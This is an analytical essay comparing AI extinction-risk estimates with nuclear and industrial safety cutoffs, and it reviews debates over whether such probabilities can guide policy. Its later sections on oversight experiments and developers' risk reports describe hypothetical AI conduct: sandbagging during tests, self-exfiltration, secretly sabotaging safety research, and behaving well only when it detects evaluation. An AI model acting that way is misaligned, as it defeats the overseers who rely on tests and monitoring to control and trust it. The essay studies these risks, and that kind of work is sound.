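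Multiplying four small numbers also invites the mistake that makes two emergency pumps look safer than they are. Suppose each layer would work 90% of the time if the layers were independent. But suppose that the first two fail because companies are racing each other to build powerful AI, and that the race leaves so little time for safety work that the other two layers each fail half the time. The probability of destruction is then

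0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25%

which is 25 times the figure in the first row.

#### What the superforecasters' estimate implies

The best-known low estimate comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. The AI experts' median was 3%. Both groups counted a world population below 5,000 as extinction.

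To compare a probability p over T years with a frequency cutoff, assume that the risk is the same every year:

yearly rate = −ln(1 − p)/T

For the superforecasters, p is 0.0038 and T is about 78 years, so the rate is about 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year. That is a hundred times the lowest cutoff in NEI 18-04, the US nuclear industry's guidance for advanced reactors. A reactor accident sequence with that frequency would be a beyond-design-basis event, which the designer still has to analyse.

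Another comparison doesn't depend on the number of reactors. Extinction kills practically everyone, so its yearly probability is also each person's yearly risk of dying from it. The NRC's benchmark for the risk of early death from a reactor accident is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year for someone living near a reactor. The median estimate from the superforecasters, the more optimistic group, is also a hundred times that benchmark.

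But the risk in their forecasts varied from year to year. They also gave medians for 2030 and 2050, and subtracting each median from the next shows roughly when they expected the danger.

| Period | Probability of extinction from AI | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 to 2030 | 0.0001% | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.03% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.35% | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |

A regulator who looked only as far as 2030 could have screened out the risk under either NEI's cutoff or the 10⁻⁶ cutoff proposed in DG-1454. The forecast therefore supported Marcus's narrower claim about the next few years, but it does not justify waiting, because a government may need many years to pass laws and negotiate treaties.

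#### Later evidence and higher estimates

The 2022 estimate is now mainly of historical interest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares the tournament's short-term predictions with what happened. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, while experts had given 24.6%. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025.

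These misses matter because the superforecasters' view of extinction depended partly on their view of AI progress. In a follow-up survey, their median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. But across the tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so the misses do not show that the most worried participants were right.

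A newer panel gave higher figures for a less extreme outcome. In May and June 2026, experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 10% if progress by 2030 is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

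AI researchers have given even higher estimates in surveys. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the main question from a large 2023 survey, which asked about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Because the question had no deadline, these figures can't be converted to yearly probabilities. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean of 14.4% for the next 100 years.

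| Estimate | Outcome | Probability | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | Over 10% of people die, by 2100 | 2% | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | Over 10% of people die, by 2100 | 10% | 1.4 × 10⁻³ |
| AI researchers, 2023 (mean) | Extinction within 100 years | 14.4% | 1.6 × 10⁻³ |
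| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction within ten years | Over 10% | Over 10⁻² |

Hubinger's estimate would put extinction at the top of NEI's scale, among the events a plant should expect during its life. His estimate was for future systems. According to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), he called the risk from existing models low and said he worried that AI might soon begin to improve itself.

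Many well-known estimates cannot go in such a table. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sees a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. In his sceptical essay *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), the psychologist Steven Pinker notes that the blogger Scott Alexander has put the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three, without giving dates.

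People also lose the time period when they repeat a figure, as they do with failure rates per hour. The journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" and then describes the estimate as a chance of destruction by 2030, which more than doubles the implied yearly rate.

Hadshar's summary includes an estimate below the nuclear cutoffs, by a forecaster named Fodor, of 0.0005% by 2120, or about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per year. To stay below 10⁻⁶ per year for the rest of this century, a sceptic needs a total probability under about 1 in 13,000. That is possible, but finding the scenarios far-fetched is not enough to justify it. The sceptic must also be very confident in their own argument, since even a 1% chance that it is wrong, with a 1% chance of catastrophe in that case, gives a probability of 1 in 10,000.

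#### Limits of the comparison

The AI figures are degrees of belief about something that can happen only once. An engineer's estimate of how often a coolant pump will fail is also partly a belief, but it draws on records of many pumps, and there are no such records for civilizations that built superintelligence. The yearly rates also spread the risk evenly over time, whereas any danger would probably be concentrated in the years after people first build systems capable of causing it.

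Industrial cutoffs usually apply to one event or sequence, while "extinction from AI" covers many routes to the same result. An analyst could divide the superforecasters' figure of 5 × 10⁻⁵ into more than a hundred equally likely scenarios and use NEI's cutoff to exclude every one. It is fairer to compare the combined figure with a limit on total risk, such as the benchmark for individual deaths.

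The outcomes also differ in severity. Core damage at Three Mile Island caused no known immediate deaths, while a yearly extinction probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵ means about 400,000 expected deaths a year in a population of 8 billion. Cutoffs designed for reactor accidents are therefore far too lenient for extinction, if they apply to it at all.

The comparison shows that someone who accepts the superforecasters' median cannot cite safety engineers' practice as a reason to ignore the risk, though it does not show that any of the estimates is correct.

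### Is the probability too uncertain to guide policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject all these numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for existential risk from AI.

One way to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe is to count similar past events, as car insurers do. Forecasters have compared human extinction from AI to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these comparisons can't be used to estimate how likely people are to build superintelligence or lose control of it.

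The second way to estimate the probability of a rare event is to calculate it from a reliable theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. AI risk depends on future inventions and on how governments behave, and no comparable theory covers those.

That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, the AI expert at the 75th percentile gave a 12% chance of extinction by 2100, while the superforecaster at the 25th percentile gave a figure at least a hundred times lower. The participants' written explanations contained much the same speculation anyone might offer.

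#### Can a track record help?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a record of success can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks, though a forecaster who cannot explain an estimate might still point to one. They imagine a perfect forecaster and a second who is equally good but never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between zero and one, telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with one standard scoring rule and about a trillion with another.

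Those numbers are so large because only one forecast in a hundred concerns a rare event. Someone who tested the second forecaster only on rare events would learn much faster. If 300 unrelated events each have a 1% chance of happening, the probability that none happens is about 5%. So if the forecaster gave 300 such events a 1% chance each and none happened, that would be fairly strong evidence of exaggeration.

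This weakens the mathematical point but not the more important one, that a forecaster who has judged 300 rare floods and coups well may still have no special insight into AI. The 2022 tournament supports Narayanan and Kapoor here, since it found no useful link between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risk.

They also give reasons to think the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. One common scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to round up. They acknowledge reasons for underestimation too, but find them less persuasive and set them aside. They think the burden of proof should fall on people who want to restrict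 others' freedom.

#### Replies from Tokson and Bengio

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson replies that governments have long regulated dangers that nobody could quantify precisely, including climate change, pandemics and genetic modification. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a state should not limit freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson thinks this principle would invalidate a large share of existing law.

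Tokson also thinks the estimates are better supported than Narayanan and Kapoor allow. A forecaster can divide the question into parts and find precedents for each. AI already exceeds human ability in many narrow fields, some systems have pursued goals their designers did not intend, and more capable species have driven others to extinction. Multiplying the estimates for the parts gives an overall probability. This makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but the result is still imprecise. *AI Survival Stories* divides the question into four parts, and different estimates for each produce overall probabilities from 0.01% to 66%.

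When nobody can quantify a risk, Tokson recommends a "maximin" policy, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. But almost any policy could conceivably have a terrible outcome. Slowing AI down, for example, might delay a vaccine that would have stopped a pandemic. Tokson restricts the rule to cases with a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe, but a policymaker then needs at least a rough estimate of the risk to know whether the rule applies. Tokson's evidence is that a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or its equivalent at 10% or more. However, the median answer to the 2023 survey question quoted above was 5%, so most researchers gave less than 10%.

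In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, accepts that nobody has a quantitative model of the risk. He compares the survey figures to economists' long-term predictions, which people can trust to some extent. He thinks the figures are not enough to determine policy by themselves but are an important signal from people who understand the technology. He adds that policymakers can also weigh non-numerical arguments, such as that nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligent system behave as its developers intend.

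#### What engineers do without data

Safety engineers often face hazards with no useful failure record, and they seldom exclude a hazard for that reason. Aircraft manufacturers have to assume a flight control jam because they cannot show that one is extremely improbable. Under DG-1454, the more uncertain an event is, the harder it is to exclude.

Applying the same approach to the 2022 forecasts would give more weight to the higher estimates. The superforecaster at the 75th percentile gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, or about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per year. A reactor event with that frequency would be above the lower limit of the design basis. The spread of opinion among forecasters is not a confidence interval, so this comparison only illustrates how the two fields treat uncertainty.

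Engineers, however, usually know how the hazard could cause harm, even when they cannot say how often it will. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI extinction to an alien landing is unfair, because nobody has any evidence for an alien landing, whereas companies are deliberately building more capable AI and researchers can study how existing systems misbehave. But the path from that misbehaviour to extinction is much less clear than the path from a flood to a failed generator.

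The other difference is who bears the burden of proof. A reactor owner needs a licence, so doubt about safety counts against the owner. Narayanan and Kapoor start from a society in which people may develop software unless the state can justify stopping them, so doubt counts against the regulator. No fact about probabilities settles which starting point is right for AI. The choice depends on whether one thinks of an advanced AI system as an ordinary product or as a reactor.

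Excluding a risk from a safety analysis requires good evidence that the risk is small, and an unreliable estimate doesn't provide it. An unreliable estimate also doesn't justify any particular restriction, but it is a reason to keep studying the danger and to prefer measures that help over a wide range of probabilities, like the portable pumps that American reactors acquired after Fukushima.

Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this conclusion. They want governments to adopt policies that are compatible with many estimates of the risk and useful even if it is negligible. A commenter on their essay reasonably asked whether the policies should also be useful if the risk is high. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but it is hard to see how they could know this if nobody can estimate that risk. They later proposed treating "speculative"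 risks as a separate category, an idea that AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes.

### Is it a case of Pascal's mugging?

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn about using such estimates in expected value calculations. Some people assign extinction an enormous negative value because it would prevent all future lives. On that view, preventing it should be everyone's top priority, however improbable it is. If someone would recommend the same policy at 10% and at one in a trillion, the probability doesn't affect their decision, and new evidence could hardly change it. Anyone who reasons this way faces all the philosophical problems with fanaticism.

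Bengio answers that the probabilities are not tiny. He cites the survey median of 5%, which he says is not "Pascal's wager territory". He adds that nobody needs to treat the loss as infinite, because advanced AI could cause many lesser harms that are still unacceptable.

Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is 38 times Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000. It is also large enough to matter without counting future generations, since multiplying it by 8 billion people gives about 30 million expected deaths by 2100. The tournament's participants also seem to have thought the risk mattered. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among efforts to prevent different catastrophes, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share.

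#### The chance of making a difference

A better version of the objection concerns what one person can achieve. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) is undecided about the size of the risk. He discusses a plan to involve mathematicians in AI safety and says that reducing the probability of extinction by 0.1% would be worth more than eight million lives in expectation.

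Suppose it would take 1,000 mathematicians to achieve that reduction, with each lowering the probability of extinction equally, by one in a million. Each mathematician's work would save about 8,000 lives in expectation, but would almost certainly make no difference. Someone who follows Buffon would ignore such a small chance and work on something else, even if they were very worried about a 10% chance of extinction.

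If all 1,000 reason like this, they give up a combined risk reduction of 1 in 1,000, which is too large to ignore even by Buffon's standard. The towns that each neglect a small risk make the same mistake. A government deciding whether to fund the whole group should consider the combined effect, so the objection is weak against public policy. It is stronger against asking an individual to give up a career for a project with almost no chance of success, particularly if nobody knows whether the project would reduce the risk or increase it.

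#### How much depends on the number

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a rough estimate can appear to justify drastic measures. If each death avoided is valued at $10 million, as for the reactor accident in the previous section, eliminating the risk for one year would have the following benefit.

| Yearly probability of extinction | Expected deaths per year | Value of eliminating the risk for a year |
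|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ (superforecasters, 2022) | 400,000 | $4 trillion |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 4,000 | $40 billion |
| 5 × 10⁻⁸ (Fodor) | 400 | $4 billion |

These values differ by a factor of 1,000, so the choice of estimate could determine whether halting AI development is worth the high cost. The choice matters much less for a $50 million research programme, which would be worth its cost even with the lowest estimate if it removed a little over 1% of one year's risk. The main doubt about such a programme is whether it would work, and a more precise probability of extinction would not resolve that.

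### Proposals for numerical limits

An estimate of AI risk is more useful to a regulator who has a limit to compare it with. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung examined such limits in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold might, for example, cap how many percentage points a new model may add to the probability of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage.

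AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. Each threshold describes an ability that would call for stronger safeguards, such as being able to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Testers can check for a capability more reliably than they can estimate the probability of harm. But a company can set a capability threshold without stating how much risk it accepts or why it chose that threshold.

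Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend combining risk thresholds with capability thresholds. A company would decide how much risk is acceptable, set its capability thresholds accordingly, and rely mainly on those when deciding whether to release a model. They think risk thresholds could play a more direct part if risk estimates improve, and that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set risk thresholds. In 2025 the non-profit SaferAI proposed a similar scheme, in which a developer states its risk tolerance, preferably in numbers, and uses it to derive measurable thresholds for capabilities and safeguards.

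This resembles how a reactor designer uses a hazard curve to convert a frequency into a flood height. An AI developer has no equally good way to connect a test score with a probability of catastrophe, so the numbers at the top of the scheme may have little influence on the thresholds at the bottom.

#### Compton's three in a million

Physicists faced an early version of this problem during the Second World War. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could start a runaway fusion reaction in the atmosphere and destroy all life on Earth. Hans Bethe and others checked the physics and found that this would not happen. In a 1946 report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller concluded that burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it at any temperature. They nevertheless called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a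 satisfactory experimental basis.

Arthur Compton, a physicist who had led part of the atomic bomb project, spoke to the novelist Pearl Buck for a 1959 magazine article. By her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculations put the chance slightly lower.

Bethe objected to this story and insisted that ignition was impossible rather than improbable. The wartime argument was about whether the reaction could sustain itself, and the surviving report contains no probability. The figure of three in a million may therefore have been Compton's way of expressing confidence in the physics, or Buck may have misunderstood him.

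Compton's limit of three in a million would not have been especially strict. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, it meant about 7,000 expected deaths. It is also 20 times the limit that Ord and colleagues derived for the Large Hadron Collider. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is more than 1,000 times Compton's limit, and Hubinger's 10% is more than 30,000 times.

#### The "Compton constant"

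Max Tegmark, who helped find the gap in the collider argument, named a proposed measure of AI risk after Compton. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), he and three colleagues at MIT define the Compton constant as the probability that a race to build human-level AI ends with people losing control of the Earth. Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate it before they build superintelligence, and he puts it above 90%.

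The work behind this assessment tested whether weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. The researchers used four games in which one system tries to deceive or outwit another, including a debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. They estimated how often supervision would succeed if the stronger system had a 400-point advantage on the Elo scale used in chess, enough to win about ten games out of eleven. The success rate would be about 52% in the debate game and between 9% and 14% in the other three.

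These results are useful evidence about one method of control, but they can't establish a 90% chance of losing the Earth. The games assume that the stronger system is hostile, so they leave out the probability that its goals are harmless. They also leave out bans, other safeguards and the possibility that progress stalls. Of the four layers in *AI Survival Stories*, the games measure only how often the fourth fails.

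The 1940s physicists could calculate how fast hot nitrogen loses energy. A company that reported a Compton constant of 0.001% today would have no comparable theory behind the figure, and a regulator would have little reason to accept it. Asking companies to publish their calculations could still be worthwhile, because outsiders could see which assumptions the result depends on.

### How developers set risks aside

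Companies that build the most capable AI systems already decide which dangers to study, usually without using numerical probabilities. Under its Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, OpenAI tracks a dangerous capability only if the resulting risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without the AI, and either sudden or impossible to remedy.

The plausibility criterion requires that someone can identify a way for the capability to cause severe harm, regardless of how likely that harm is. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The criterion is a reasonable way to exclude scenarios with no known mechanism, though it depends on what the company's staff can imagine.

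Excluding a risk because it can't be measured is harder to defend, since being difficult to test doesn't make a danger smaller. OpenAI partly addresses this by placing some risks that do not yet meet all the criteria in a separate group for further research. In 2025 that group included AI systems copying themselves without permission and hiding their abilities during tests.

Some AI developers have taken precautions because they were uncertain about a risk. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule this out. OpenAI made a similar decision about biological risks for its ChatGPT agent two months later. Reactor analysts who follow DG-1454 treat uncertainty the same way when their upper estimate of an event's frequency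 is above the cutoff.

#### "Very low" without a number

Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published in October 2025, is a clear example of a developer using likelihood to describe a catastrophic risk as small. Anthropic assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 might act on its own against people's intentions in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe, and judged it to be "very low, but not completely negligible".

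As evidence, the company reported that its tests had found no sign of consistent dangerous goals in the model. The model also did poorly at complicated sabotage that it would have to hide, and the company's monitoring and security would make success harder still. The report then examines specific routes to disaster, such as the model secretly weakening safety research or escaping with a copy of itself. METR, an independent organization that tests AI systems, reviewed the report and agreed with its overall conclusion but disagreed with parts of the argument. A 2026 report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a similar conclusion.

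This is a much better basis for calling a risk small than simply labeling it "incredible". The lines of argument resemble the "legs" of a British safety case for a reactor vessel, and as in that case, a single problem can undermine more than one of them. If a model behaved well because it detected that it was being tested, the evidence about its goals and the evidence about its abilities could both be wrong.

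"Very low" also has no agreed meaning. A reader can't tell whether Anthropic means one in a thousand or one in a million, or whether the next model's "very low" is higher than the last one's. Numbers would let people compare reports and add up their risk estimates, though they would not make the judgement more accurate.

Adding up the risks matters because each report covers one model for a limited time. If every new model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe, and developers worldwide released 50 a year, the combined chance would be about 0.5% a year, even though each report could truthfully describe its own model's risk as very low. The models would also become more capable, so an assessment of this year's model is little guide to the risk from one released in five years. Hubinger can therefore call the risk from existing models low and still put the chance of extinction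 within a decade above 10%.

#### The European code of practice

Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter requires signatories to assess four risks from their most capable models: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories cannot drop any of the four at the start because they judge it too unlikely, much as DG-1454 keeps certain events in a reactor's design basis regardless of their frequency.

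The developer considers likelihood later, when it estimates the probability and severity of each harm and decides whether the risk is acceptable. Under the code, these estimates can be numbers or verbal ratings, such as "unlikely" in a risk matrix. The code doesn't set a maximum probability for any of the four risks, and developers define their own levels of acceptable risk, mainly in terms of what a model can do. Two companies could therefore both rate loss of control as "unlikely" and mean probabilities a thousand times apart.
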